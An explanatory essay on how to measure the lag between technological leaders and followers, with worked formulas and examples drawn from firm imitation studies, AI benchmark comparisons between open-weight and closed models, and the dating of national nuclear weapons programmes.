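# Measuring how quickly followers catch up to a technological frontier

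## Why anyone measures a technological lag, and the terms needed

A technological lag is how much later one country, company or group reaches a technical capability than another. The *leader* is whoever reaches the capability first, and a *follower* is whoever reaches it later. Economists have measured such lags between firms since at least the 1960s, political scientists have measured them between states that sought nuclear weapons, and researchers now measure them between developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The practical purpose is to estimate how long it will take others to get something dangerous or valuable once a leader has built it.

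A government may need to estimate how soon a rival could build a new weapon before deciding whether to build it first. Some officials may favour holding back, while a colleague objects that restraint is pointless because the rival will build the weapon anyway. The strength of that objection depends on how long the rival would take. If it would take six months, holding back gives up a lead and postpones the danger only briefly. If it would take twenty years, there may be time for a treaty or for defences. Past lags are indirect evidence at best, because past followers had a leader to learn from, even if they learned only that the technology could work. A rival with nobody ahead of it might be slower.

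Once a leader has developed a capability, defenders want to know how long they have to prepare before it reaches people who would misuse it. In computer security, for example, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported in October 2026 that the best freely downloadable AI model had the cyber capabilities that the best restricted models had shown six to seven months earlier. Their finding appears on the *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

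A firm wants to know what its lead is worth. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, review the evidence on "first-mover advantage", the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. Makadok found in 1998 that, among money market mutual funds, first movers held an average market share of 29.2 per cent, second movers 19.2 per cent and third movers 5.7 per cent. The pioneer's advantage in share is generally larger when competitors take longer to enter. The advantage in profit is less dependable. Boulding and Christen, using a large database of businesses, found that pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Lieberman and Montgomery also stress that early entry may not be the cause of a pioneer's success. A firm may enter first because it is unusually capable, and it would then have done well whenever it entered.

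### Three quantities that share a name

Britain's lag in nuclear weapons can be correctly measured in two ways, both of which use the first nuclear test, meaning the first time a state sets off a nuclear explosive device. Britain's *time behind the leader* is a little over seven years, from the world's first test, by the United States in July 1945, to Britain's own in October 1952. Its *programme duration*, the time from the start of a state's weapons programme to its first success, is less than six years, counting from the British government's decision to build a bomb in January 1947. Other starting dates for Britain are defensible and would give a different duration. The two measures can differ widely. A state that began work in 1970 and tested in 1975 would have run a shorter programme than Britain's but would still have been thirty years behind the United States.

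A first test is convenient because it either happens or does not, and other countries can usually detect it. It serves as a *threshold*, meaning a fixed level of performance or an event whose first attainment we time. The *crossing lag* is the time between the leader's and the follower's first attainment of the same threshold, and it is the cleanest version of time behind the leader. Choosing the threshold takes care. Lieberman and Montgomery point out that different firms can be first with a technology, first to sell a product, and first to develop the market. They disagree with Golder and Tellis over whether Xerox was a follower in copiers or the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. The dispute is about how broadly to define the market, not about the firm's history, but it determines whether Xerox counts as a leader or a follower.

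AI has no equivalent of a first explosion, so researchers set thresholds on test scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, used to score many models. The most common comparison is between open-weight and closed models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that its developer adjusts in training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A *closed* model stays on the computers of its developer or of hosts that the developer licenses, and outsiders can only send it requests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of benchmark results, includes an example of two models crossing the same threshold. The American company OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model, in September 2024, and R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese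 company DeepSeek, crossed the threshold 4.3 months later. According to the analysis, it is not obvious whether 4.3 months was the gap when o1-preview was released or the gap when R1 caught up.

*Today's gap* is the difference in performance between leader and follower on one date. It is measured in points on some scale rather than in time, so it is also called the *score gap*. The leader's performance is usually the *frontier*, the best performance that anyone has shown by a given date. The frontier can be thought of as a dated list of record holders. Epoch AI keeps such a list for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that it estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the record was 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, 142.7 with o1 that December and 144.6 with Google DeepMind's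 Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. A follower that scores 142 today is therefore at a level that the record holders passed in December 2024.

Both quantities can describe the same pair of competitors. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been, on average, four months and 8 ECI points behind the closed frontier. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5. Converting points into months at the frontier's average pace greatly overstates this lag. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The mismatch is probably partly because frontier models improve in jumps. When a leader releases a much better model, the gap in points widens at once, but the date on which the leader passed the follower's present level stays the same.

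*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example using a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months before GLM-5.2. By then, the closed frontier had moved to 60 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Someone who knew only the 3.4-month lag or only the nine-point gap could not work out the other.

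So the right measure depends on who needs it. Officials who want to know when a rival will finish need its programme duration and the date it started or would start. Defenders need the time behind the leader, because they count the time they have from the leader's success. A firm whose customers compare products side by side has reason to care about today's score gap, because a buyer who wants the better product this week has little interest in when the weaker one will catch up. Nuclear tests hardly allow a score gap, since one state has tested and the other has not, and comparing their arsenals would measure something else.

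### How quickly firms learn, imitate and enter

Economists timed followers in ordinary industries long before anyone scored AI models. A follower first needs information. In 1985 Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, observed that there were no systematic studies of how fast technological information leaks to rival firms, so he obtained data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally learned the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year, which Lieberman and Montgomery take to mean a year from the product's introduction. The two list the likely channels as employees who change jobs, research publications, informal talk among engineers, reverse engineering, and plant tours. These intervals end when the rival has the information,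 and it may still need years of work before it can sell anything.

Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner examined that work in an earlier study, published in 1981. They gathered data on the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the sample came from major firms in the American Northeast, with both firms and products chosen "more or less at random". Imitators had already appeared for 34 of the products, so the data for those are actual costs and times. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firm. On average, imitation took about 70 per cent of the innovator's time and about 65 per cent of its cost.

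The 70 per cent refers to imitation time, which Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, counts from the beginning of the imitator's own applied research, if there was any, to the date the imitative product goes on sale. In the terms above, that is a programme duration, and it does not measure how far behind the innovator the imitator finished. Suppose an innovator needs five years and a rival needs 70 per cent of that, or three and a half. If the rival starts as soon as it learns of the innovator's decision, 18 months in, the two finish at the same time. This is an extreme case, because few rivals would commit money on the mere news of a decision, and those that did would have less to copy. If the rival instead waits until a year after the launch, when the details have leaked, it finishes four and a half years behind.

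Individual cases also varied widely around the averages. In roughly half of them, the imitator took either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to the innovator's technological edge, often know-how from long experience with related products, which patents do not disclose. By the firms' own estimates, patents raised the cost of imitating a patented product by a median of 11 per cent. The firms believed that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 per cent.

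In the same sample, rivals imitated 60 per cent of the patented, successful innovations within four years of their introduction. For the other 40 per cent, we know only that the lag was more than four years, if rivals imitated them at all. Such a case, still unfinished when the data end, is called a *censored case*. Leaving out censored cases makes followers look faster than they are.

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured time behind the leader directly. For 46 major product innovations in the United States, they measured the time from a product's commercial introduction until later competitors began to enter. The average was almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. They attribute the change largely to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which eroded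 the first mover's cost advantage, and partly to the growth of markets. The comparison is imperfect because the early and late averages describe different products. Lieberman and Montgomery also warn that the records used in this type of research may begin with the first firm that succeeded and miss pioneers that failed. The average for recent products will also be too short if it leaves out those that still have no competitor. These problems probably don't explain all of a nearly tenfold fall, though, and Mansfield's work on technology crossing borders also suggests that lags shortened. Of the technologies that American firms transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries, about 27 per cent were less than five years old in the 1960s, and about 75 per cent in 1969–78.

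Agarwal and Gort's interval ends when competitors begin to arrive, but for many purposes the later arrivals matter too. Mansfield reports that in the American coal, steel, railroad and brewing industries, more than ten years generally passed between the first commercial use of an important new technique and the point when all the major firms had begun to use it. Firms and countries that spent more on research tended to adopt other people's technology sooner. The lag can therefore be short for the best-equipped follower and much longer for the rest.

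## Ways to calculate a lag

Agarwal and Gort timed the entry of competitors using two dates for each product, its launch and the arrival of the first rivals. When a technology keeps improving, the leader and the followers each have many dates, and analysts can combine them in several ways. An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. The leader scores 50 on some test in month 0, 60 in month 6, 70 in month 12 and 90 in month 18. The follower scores 50 in month 5 and 60 in month 13. It is now month 20. Nobody else competes, so the frontier is the leader's best score so far.

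In these definitions, X₁(t) is the leader's best score up to month t, and X₂(t) is the follower's. T₁(x) is the first month in which the leader scored x or more, and T₂(x) is the first month in which the follower did.

The score gap compares the two sides on one date:

score gap in month t = X₁(t) − X₂(t)

Today it is 90 − 60, or 30 points. The crossing lag compares the dates on which the two sides reached one score:

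crossing lag at threshold x = T₂(x) − T₁(x)

The lag is 5 months at the threshold of 50 and 7 months (13 − 6) at 60, so the mean lag is 6 months. The thresholds of 70 and 90 have no crossing lag yet because the follower has not reached them.

### Time distance, the general form

On a chart with time on the horizontal axis, the score gap is the vertical distance between the two curves and the crossing lag is the horizontal distance. Statistics has many measures of the vertical distance, but Pavle Sicherl, an economist at the University of Ljubljana, has argued since the 1970s that the horizontal distance deserves equal standing. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, calls it time distance, or S-distance, and defines it as the number of years between the times when two units reach a specified level of an indicator. The units can be countries, regions or social groups,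 and the indicator can be income, nutrition or anything else with a dated record. A crossing lag between two AI developers is a time distance in which the indicator is a test score.

The two distances can leave very different impressions. In *Gender Differences in Life Expectancy in the EU*, Sicherl found that women's life expectancy in the European Union was 5.9 years longer than men's in 2010, a difference of less than 8 per cent. Women had reached the men's 2010 level in 1983, so the time distance was 27 years. Sicherl argues that people weigh the two measures differently and that a realistic judgement needs both.

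Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, applied the same idea to ten technologies, with the United States as the fixed leader. For each country they calculated how many years earlier the United States had last used the technology as intensively. Uruguay's electricity production per person in 1990 was at the American level of 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. The method needs a long historical record for the leader but only one recent figure for each follower. Every lag is measured in years, so Comin and colleagues could compare lags in electricity with lags in computers.

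Followers can overtake a fixed leader. In 2002 some countries were ahead of the United States in mobile phone use, and they appear in the results with a lag of zero. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* instead allows negative lags in a chart of the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, where a point below zero marks an OpenAI model that arrived after Anthropic had reached the same score. If the frontier is the best result from anyone, the lag cannot be negative.

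### Looking back and looking ahead

A crossing lag is defined for a particular threshold. To measure how far behind the follower is today, an analyst has to start from a date instead. The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level, and in the example it has two reasonable values.

The follower's best score is 60. The leader's model with that score came out in month 6, so the model that the follower has matched is 14 months old:

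age of the matched model = t − T₁(X₂(t))

But the frontier stayed at 60 until month 12, when the leader reached 70. The frontier was therefore last no better than the follower 8 months ago:

time since the frontier passed the follower = t − (first month in which the leader scored *more* than X₂(t))

Both figures are correct, and people use the same name for both. The frontier has been above the follower's present score for 8 months, and somebody first reached that score 14 months ago. The 6-month difference is the time the leader spent at 60. The two formulas give nearly the same result for something that grows a little every year, such as electricity use, but different results when progress comes in rare, large steps.

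The forward-looking lag runs the other way, from today until the follower reaches today's frontier:

forward-looking lag in month t = T₂(X₁(t)) − t

The forward-looking lag can be calculated only for past months, because nobody can know when the follower will reach today's frontier of 90. In month 6 the frontier was 60, and the follower reached that level in month 13, so the lag in month 6 was 7 months. In month 10 the frontier was still 60, so the lag was 3 months.

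Sicherl makes the same distinction under the names *ex post* and *ex ante* time distance. The two can differ widely, as his figures for hourly wages in Finnish manufacturing show. Women's real wages in 1981 equalled men's in 1970, so the *ex post* distance was 11 years. To calculate the *ex ante* distance, he had to assume a growth rate, and he used women's recent trend of 1.3 per cent a year. At that rate, women would have needed about 21 years to reach men's 1981 level.

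Analysts who want to know whether lags are getting longer must also choose which date to plot each lag at. The 7-month lag at the threshold of 60, for example, could be plotted at month 6, when the leader reached the threshold, or at month 13, when the follower did. Using the leader's date biases the most recent points toward short lags. Any lag that began within the past 8 months and has already ended must be shorter than 8 months, since a longer one would still be running. Followers therefore appear to be speeding up even when they are not. Using the follower's date avoids this bias because every lag that ended on a given date can be measured in full, however long ago it began. The drawback is that the latest point describes a frontier from some time ago.

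### When no scores match

Unlike the follower in the example, real followers rarely match the leader's old scores exactly. Suppose the follower had scored 65 instead of 60 in month 13. The leader's closest models scored 60 in month 6 and 70 in month 12, so the follower is 7 months behind if measured from the lower-scoring model and 1 month behind if measured from the higher-scoring one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 points out that one of these choices overestimates the lag and the other underestimates it, and prefers to fit smooth lines to both sets of scores and compare the lines.

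Comin and colleagues interpolate by assuming that the leader moved in a straight line between two recorded values and finding the date at which that line reaches the follower's level. If the leader scored 60 in month 6 and 70 in month 12, the line reaches 65 in month 9, so a follower that scores 65 in month 13 has a lag of 4 months. This is sensible for electricity, because US production did keep rising between surveys. It is less realistic for software releases, because nobody in this example had shown a score of 65 by month 9.

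With the original data, an ordinary least-squares line through the leader's four scores and another through the follower's two put the follower 10.4 months behind in month 20. This estimate falls between the 8 and the 14, and it does not depend on which neighbouring model the analyst picks. But the follower's line reaches almost 69 in month 20, nine points above the highest score the follower has shown. That may be accurate if the follower has a better model in its laboratory, but it overstates the follower's progress if that progress has stalled.

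### Turning points into months

Sometimes only today's scores are at hand, together with a rough idea of how fast the frontier moves. Dividing one by the other gives a lag in months:

converted lag = score gap ÷ leader's points per month

The leader gained 40 points in 18 months, or about 2.2 points a month. At that pace, gaining 30 points takes 13.5 months. This is close to the 14 months since the matched model came out, and more than double the mean crossing lag of 6 months.

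The lag depends heavily on the pace used to convert the gap into time. The leader gained 20 points in its last six months, and at that rate the 30-point gap equals a lag of 9 months. At the rate of its first twelve months, the lag is 18 months. Sicherl divides the gap by the leader's average yearly increase to get an *ex post* distance, and by the follower's to get an *ex ante* distance. The follower in the example gained 10 points in the 8 months between its two releases. At that rate it would reach 90 in month 37, 24 months after its last release.

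Reaching 90 would not mean drawing level, because the leader will have moved on. For indicators that grow by a steady percentage, Sicherl gives separate formulas for the two events, where ln is the natural logarithm:

time to reach the leader's present level = ln(leader's level ÷ follower's level) ÷ follower's growth rate

time to draw level = ln(leader's level ÷ follower's level) ÷ (follower's growth rate − leader's growth rate)

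The figure of 21 years for Finnish women comes from the upper formula. The lower formula gives a meaningful answer only if the follower grows faster than the leader. The same is true for straight-line growth. The invented follower does not meet this condition, because it gains 1.25 points a month while the leader gains 2.2. It eventually reaches every score the leader has already shown, but it never catches up with the leader.

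Converting a gap in level into time works well when progress is steady. In the European Union, according to Sicherl, women's life expectancy took an average of 4.6 years to rise by one year. Multiplying the 5.9-year difference between women and men by 4.6 gives 27 years, the same as the time distance read directly from the records. Conversion works badly just after the leader's level jumps. When the leader went from 70 to 90 in month 18, the converted lag grew by 9 months at once, though no date in the past had changed. Such jumps probably explain much of the mismatch between the gaps in points and the gaps in months in Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models.

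A deeper objection to conversion is that points are somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the scores are percentages of tasks solved. Someone might just as well report the odds of solving a task, which are 1 to 1 at a score of 50, 1.5 to 1 at 60 and 9 to 1 at 90. The leader then gained 8 units in 18 months and is 7.5 units ahead, so the converted lag is almost 17 months instead of 13.5. The crossing lags are still 5 and 7 months, because restating the scores does not change when each level was reached. Sicherl counts this among the merits of time distance, which, when read directly from the data, stays the same under any transformation of the scale that keeps the order of the values. This is a strong reason to prefer time distance for test scores, because nobody can say whether the step from 80 to 90 is as large as the step from 50 to 60.

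### Thresholds that the follower has not reached

The mean crossing lag of 6 months leaves out the two levels that the follower has not yet matched. The leader reached 70 eight months ago and 90 two months ago, so these lags are censored at 8 and 2 months, meaning they will be at least that long. Treating them as if they had ended today makes the estimate worse. The mean of 5, 7, 8 and 2 is 5.5, which is lower than before even though one of the added lags is already longer than either completed lag.

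Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. Their standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which includes each unfinished case until its last observation and then drops it.

1. Put the four durations in order: 2 months (unfinished), 5 months, 7 months, 8 months (unfinished). At the start, the share of thresholds still uncaught is 1.
2. At 2 months the threshold of 90 drops out. The follower did not catch it then, so the share stays at 1.
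3. At 5 months three thresholds are still under observation, and the follower catches one of them. Two thirds survive, so the share falls to 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.
4. At 7 months two thresholds are left, and the follower catches one. Half survive, so the share falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
5. At 8 months the last threshold drops out, still uncaught, and the estimate ends at 1/3.

The median lag is 7 months, the earliest duration at which the share still uncaught is one half or less. The median of only the two completed lags is 6 months. The method cannot give an ordinary mean here because the longest case is unfinished and could end at any length above 8 months.

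Kaplan-Meier assumes that unfinished cases would go on like the others that had lasted equally long. That is doubtful if the latest thresholds are harder to reach. The leader's last step was twice as large as its earlier ones, so the follower may need longer to match it than the two completed lags suggest. The same doubt applies to weapons programmes that a state had not finished when the data end. A lag can also be only partly measured because the leader's record does not go back far enough. Comin and colleagues had figures for American income per head back to 1600, and Botswana in 1950 was poorer than America was then, so they knew only that its lag exceeded 350 years.

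The calculation also treats the four thresholds as independent, although a single model can cross more than one of them. Suppose the follower releases a model in month 21 that scores 90. It crosses 70 and 90 on the same day, with lags of 9 and 3 months. If a training fault had delayed that model until month 24, both lags would have been three months longer.

A finer grid of thresholds produces more cases from the same models. With a threshold at every fifth point from 50 to 90, the example has nine cases instead of four. The Kaplan-Meier median is still 7, but the mean of the completed lags rises from 6 to 6.3, because the follower's step from 50 to 60 now crosses two thresholds and counts twice. With a threshold at every point, the mean is 6.8. Treating the nine cases as independent evidence would also make the margin of error far too narrow. One remedy is to count each pair of leading and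 following models only once. Another is to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole models, so that all the thresholds one model crossed stay together.

### Averages over thresholds and averages over days

Between releases, the follower's lag grows by one day each day. The table covers the example from the follower's first result to the present, with times in months.

| Month | Event | Score gap | Time since the frontier passed the follower | Age of the matched model |
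|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Follower scores 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | Leader scores 60 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | Leader scores 70 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 13 | Follower scores 60 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 | Leader scores 90 | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 | Today | 30 | 8 | 14 |

Just before the follower's release in month 13, the leader's model it had matched was 13 months old. On the day of the release, this time lag dropped to 7 months, and it has since climbed to 14, so it forms a sawtooth on a chart. The score gap stays level for months, jumps when the leader releases a model and falls when the follower does.

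The same six results give three different lags. Over all the days from month 5 to month 20, the age of the matched model averages 9.7 months, and the time since the frontier passed the follower averages 3.7 months. The mean crossing lag is 6 months.

The crossing lag is the age of the matched model on the day the follower catches up, which is the lowest point of each tooth. An average over thresholds therefore leaves out the months of waiting for the next release. An average over days includes them, and it gives more weight to models that the follower goes longer without improving on. yaroslavvb's chart of open-weight models uses thresholds. It includes only the 23 of 324 tracked models that beat every earlier open-weight model, and it measures the time from the first closed model that scored at least as well to each open-weight model's release. Two months after the latest release, the matched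 model is two months older than the lag shown on such a chart.

The better average depends on the question. An official who asks on an arbitrary day how old the follower's capabilities are needs the average over days. Someone who asks how long a new capability will remain exclusive needs the average of the crossing lags, including unfinished ones. With either measure, the gap can vary over time even if every score and date is exactly right, so its spread is not a margin of error. Epoch AI, for example, reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

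### When the leader speeds up or slows down

The score gap between a leader and a follower can keep growing even when the lag in months stays constant. Suppose a follower repeats each of the leader's results exactly seven months later. In month 13 the follower scores 60 and the leader 70, a gap of 10 points. In month 19 the follower scores 70 and the leader 90, a gap of 20. The lag is still seven months, but the gap has grown because the leader gained 20 points in the seven months up to month 19, compared with 10 in the seven months up to month 13.

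At the speeds seen in AI, the same lag in months can mean very different gaps in points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. With steady growth, a follower four months behind trails by 2 points at the slower pace and almost 5 at the faster one. If the follower stays four months behind as the frontier speeds up, it loses ground in points but not in months. If the gap in points stays the same instead, the lag in months shrinks.

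In Finland, women's wages fell further behind men's in years between 1976 and 1981, even though the wage gap narrowed. The ratio of men's to women's hourly wages fell from 1.37 to 1.31, and the absolute difference also shrank. But in 1976 women earned what men had earned 7 years earlier, and by 1981 the lag was 11 years. It grew because men's wages had stagnated after years of growth above 5 per cent, and women's were rising by only about 1 per cent a year.

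## Dating the start and end of a nuclear weapons programme

Britain took less than six years to test its first nuclear bomb if its programme began in January 1947. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, date the start to October 1941, when Britain launched a wartime project called the Directorate of Tube Alloys. By their dates, the programme took eleven years. The longer figure includes the years British scientists spent on the American bomb in the Manhattan Project, while the shorter one doesn't account for what they learned there.

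Political scientists who compile data on nuclear programmes have to decide when each one started and ended. This is part of what they call coding, which means reducing a messy history to a few dates and categories that a statistical model can use. Secrecy makes this hard, but even full access to the archives would not always settle the dates. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that some governments have not decided whether they want a bomb, a condition he calls "nuclear ambivalence". Such a government's programme may have no single starting point.

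### When a programme begins

The earliest possible start is the first relevant research. In May 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues in Paris obtained a patent that covered nuclear explosives, though French leaders did not yet see what such devices could do. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France authorised a weapons programme in December 1954, and France tested a bomb in February 1960. The programme took almost 21 years counted from the patent and just over five counted from the authorisation. The first figure is a very poor measure of how fast France could build a bomb once it tried.

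Jo and Gartzke therefore date the start of a programme to the year when a state's highest decision-maker authorised it. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, similarly counts only "dedicated" projects, which follow from a clear commitment by top leaders to produce a bomb, and leaves out tentative exploration and diplomatic feints. The rule works well for the United States, because Franklin Roosevelt approved a plan to develop nuclear weapons on 19 January 1942, three and a half years before the first test.

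Most later programmes left no such records. Jo and Gartzke use a second rule for all states except the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states. They date a programme's start to the year when nuclear activity visibly increased. Building or buying a reactor counts, unless it is a small one for basic research, and so does building a plant to make *fissile material*, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice they mix the two rules, dating the Indian and Pakistani programmes by prime ministers' decisions.

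The second rule can give too early a start date, because a state may buy a reactor for reasons other than weapons. Jo and Gartzke date Iraq's programme from 1973, when it began negotiating to buy reactors from France. Hymans dates the secret weapons project from 1981, eight years later. He does not regard the half-built reactor as a genuine proliferation threat, but after Israel bombed it that year, Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb. The rule can also give too late a date, if a state secretly decided to seek a weapon before outsiders could see any activity. North Korea probably launched a concerted effort between 1980 and 1982, and Jo and Gartzke chose 1982 because South Korean intelligence first reported construction at the Yongbyon nuclear site that year.

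The start of a programme can also be dated from its first dedicated funding, which distinguishes a serious programme from a leader's speech. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, spoke of building a bomb in January 1972, but significant money seems to have come only later, according to the notes to *nuclearWeaponStates*, a data set for the statistical software R. But secret budgets are at least as hard to date as secret decisions.

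Even careful coders make mistakes. In Jo and Gartzke's codebook, the heading for Yugoslavia dates the start of its first programme to 1948, but the text below it and the summary table give 1953. Using the heading's date would make the programme five years longer.

### When a programme has succeeded

Hymans uses the first nuclear test as a programme's end date wherever he can. This rule's weakness is that a state can have usable weapons without ever testing one. Jo and Gartzke instead use the date when a state first possessed nuclear weapons, and for undeclared states they count components that are ready for assembly as possession.

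Sagan stresses an earlier milestone, producing enough fissile material for a bomb, because no state can build one without it. He faults political scientists for overlooking this milestone. Jo and Gartzke also published an index of each state's capacity to make nuclear weapons, based on factors such as metal production, electricity supply and whether the state made cars and radios. In 2001 Trinidad and Tobago ranked above North Korea on this index, although North Korea had already separated plutonium and tested a bomb five years later.

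The time a state needs to turn nuclear material into a bomb is uncertain. Sagan reviews a 1977 study by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, who estimated that an advanced state with fissile material could convert it to metal, design a weapon, build it and test it within a year, if it worked on all four steps in parallel. In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues published a more detailed plan, with 196 tasks to get from processed uranium ore to six bombs. They estimated that the work would take about six and a half years at a normal pace and five in a crash programme. Both studies relied on American experience. Sagan suspects that a less competent state would take longer than Harney's team estimated, but also that a state in a hurry would skip some steps, such as the 24 weeks the plan allows for building a mock-up to check that the bomb fits its delivery vehicle.

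Making the fissile material seems to take up most of the time. According to a 2005 study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, states that enriched uranium with centrifuges took an average of 14 years to produce significant quantities. Sagan cautions that such averages mix advanced industrial states with poorer ones and ignore the tightening of export controls over time. If the averages are even roughly right, though, a state has overcome most of the technical difficulty by the date it has enough material for its first bomb.

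The most demanding standard requires a weapon the state can deliver to a target. It is also the hardest to verify, because aircraft and missiles have other uses and outsiders rarely know what they could carry.

### Three data sets

Researchers take most of their dates from three data sets. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide the path to nuclear weapons into three stages, usually called exploring, pursuing and acquiring. Roughly, a state explores when it studies the option, pursues when it works toward a weapon, and acquires when it gets one. Jo and Gartzke use only two stages, a weapons programme and possession. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, separates exploring from launching a programme, like Singh and Way, and counts a state as successful when it has deliverable weapons.

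Jo and Gartzke have no category for exploration, so they have to treat a half-hearted effort either as a programme or as nothing. They record Egypt as having no programme because it never obtained the large reactors needed to make plutonium. Sagan writes that Gamal Abdel Nasser did start one in the 1960s but underfunded it, partly because the man in charge was an ally of Nasser's chief rival. Scholars therefore disagree about whether Egypt had a programme that can be dated.

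Counts of weapons programmes also differ. Jo and Gartzke list 21 states that had one. Bleek finds that 31 states explored the possibility, 17 launched programmes and ten acquired deliverable weapons, though a June 2017 announcement of his paper gave 16 programmes. If the extra states on the longer list mostly gave up, including them makes failure look more common, even though nobody disputes what the successful states did.

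Users of a data set can easily forget how many judgements went into it. Researchers at PNNL, for example, built a model to predict which states would seek nuclear weapons and checked its output against Singh and Way's categories, which they treated as the "truth" about each country.

### The Soviet Union and Pakistan

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, according to the Nuclear Museum's timeline, so only the start is in dispute. Jo and Gartzke use February 1943, when the State Defence Committee resolved to begin a weapons programme and ordered that a laboratory be set up for it. They mention a government commission on uranium from July 1940 but do not count it. The other common choice is August 1945, when Joseph Stalin, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, put the project under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, and gave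 it the highest priority.

For Pakistan, by contrast, the end is harder to date than the start. Most accounts start the programme in 1972, when Bhutto told a group of scientists at Multan that he wanted a bomb, but it could have ended in any of three years. In 1983, Pakistani scientists reportedly carried out their first *cold test*, which sets off a bomb's conventional explosives without enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion, to see whether the mechanism works. Jo and Gartzke choose 1987, and the first nuclear test came in May 1998.

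| State | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | July 1940, uranium commission | August 1949, first test | 9 years 1 month |
| Soviet Union | February 1943, formal resolution | August 1949, first test | 6 years 6 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1945, top priority | August 1949, first test | 4 years |
| Pakistan | January 1972, Bhutto's decision | 1983, reported cold test | about 11 years |
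| Pakistan | January 1972, Bhutto's decision | 1987, presumed possession | about 15 years |
| Pakistan | January 1972, Bhutto's decision | May 1998, first test | 26 years 4 months |

The Soviet Union took almost twice as long as the United States to build a bomb if its programme began in 1943, but only about half a year longer if it began in August 1945. Counting from 1945 covers the effort that actually produced the bomb but leaves out two and a half years of earlier research. A state that launched a crash programme without such preparation would probably need more than four years.

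None of the three possible end dates for Pakistan's programme is entirely satisfactory. A successful cold test is evidence of a working design, but does not show whether the state has material for a bomb. The 1987 date is when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in the programme, strongly hinted that Pakistan could make nuclear weapons. Pakistan might have reached that capability earlier, or Khan might have exaggerated. The 1998 test is certain, but Pakistan held it within weeks of India's tests that year, and its timing reflects politics at least as much as engineering. NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology*, a dated list of reports from a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security, warns that many of its claims could not be independently verified. A range of 11 to 15 years for a first usable device is probably as precise as the public evidence allows.

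### India, Israel and South Africa

India's programme has two start dates and three possible end dates. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorised work on a nuclear explosive in late 1964. His successor, Indira Gandhi, cancelled it in 1966 and authorised a new project in 1972. India set off a nuclear device in 1974 and described the explosion as peaceful. Hymans counts from 1964 to that explosion, which gives ten years. Jo and Gartzke record two separate programmes, and timing only the second gives two years.

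Two years is surely too short, because the 1972 project presumably benefited from earlier work. Jo and Gartzke note that scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre kept developing nuclear explosives from 1967 to 1971 without the government's authorisation. Their rule requires a decision by the country's leaders, so it excludes this work from both programmes.

Jo and Gartzke also reject 1974, the year of India's first nuclear explosion, as the end date, because India held back from making weapons at that point. They date possession to 1988, when India had components ready for quick assembly and possible dispersal to an air base. That is 24 years after Shastri's decision, or 16 after Gandhi's. Counting to the weapons tests of 1998 adds another ten years. Hymans ends India's count at its first explosion, but ends Pakistan's when it allegedly had operational weapons that it had not tested.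 Using first tests for both would give 26 years for Pakistan and ten for India. Jo and Gartzke's possession dates give 15 years for Pakistan and 16 or 24 for India.

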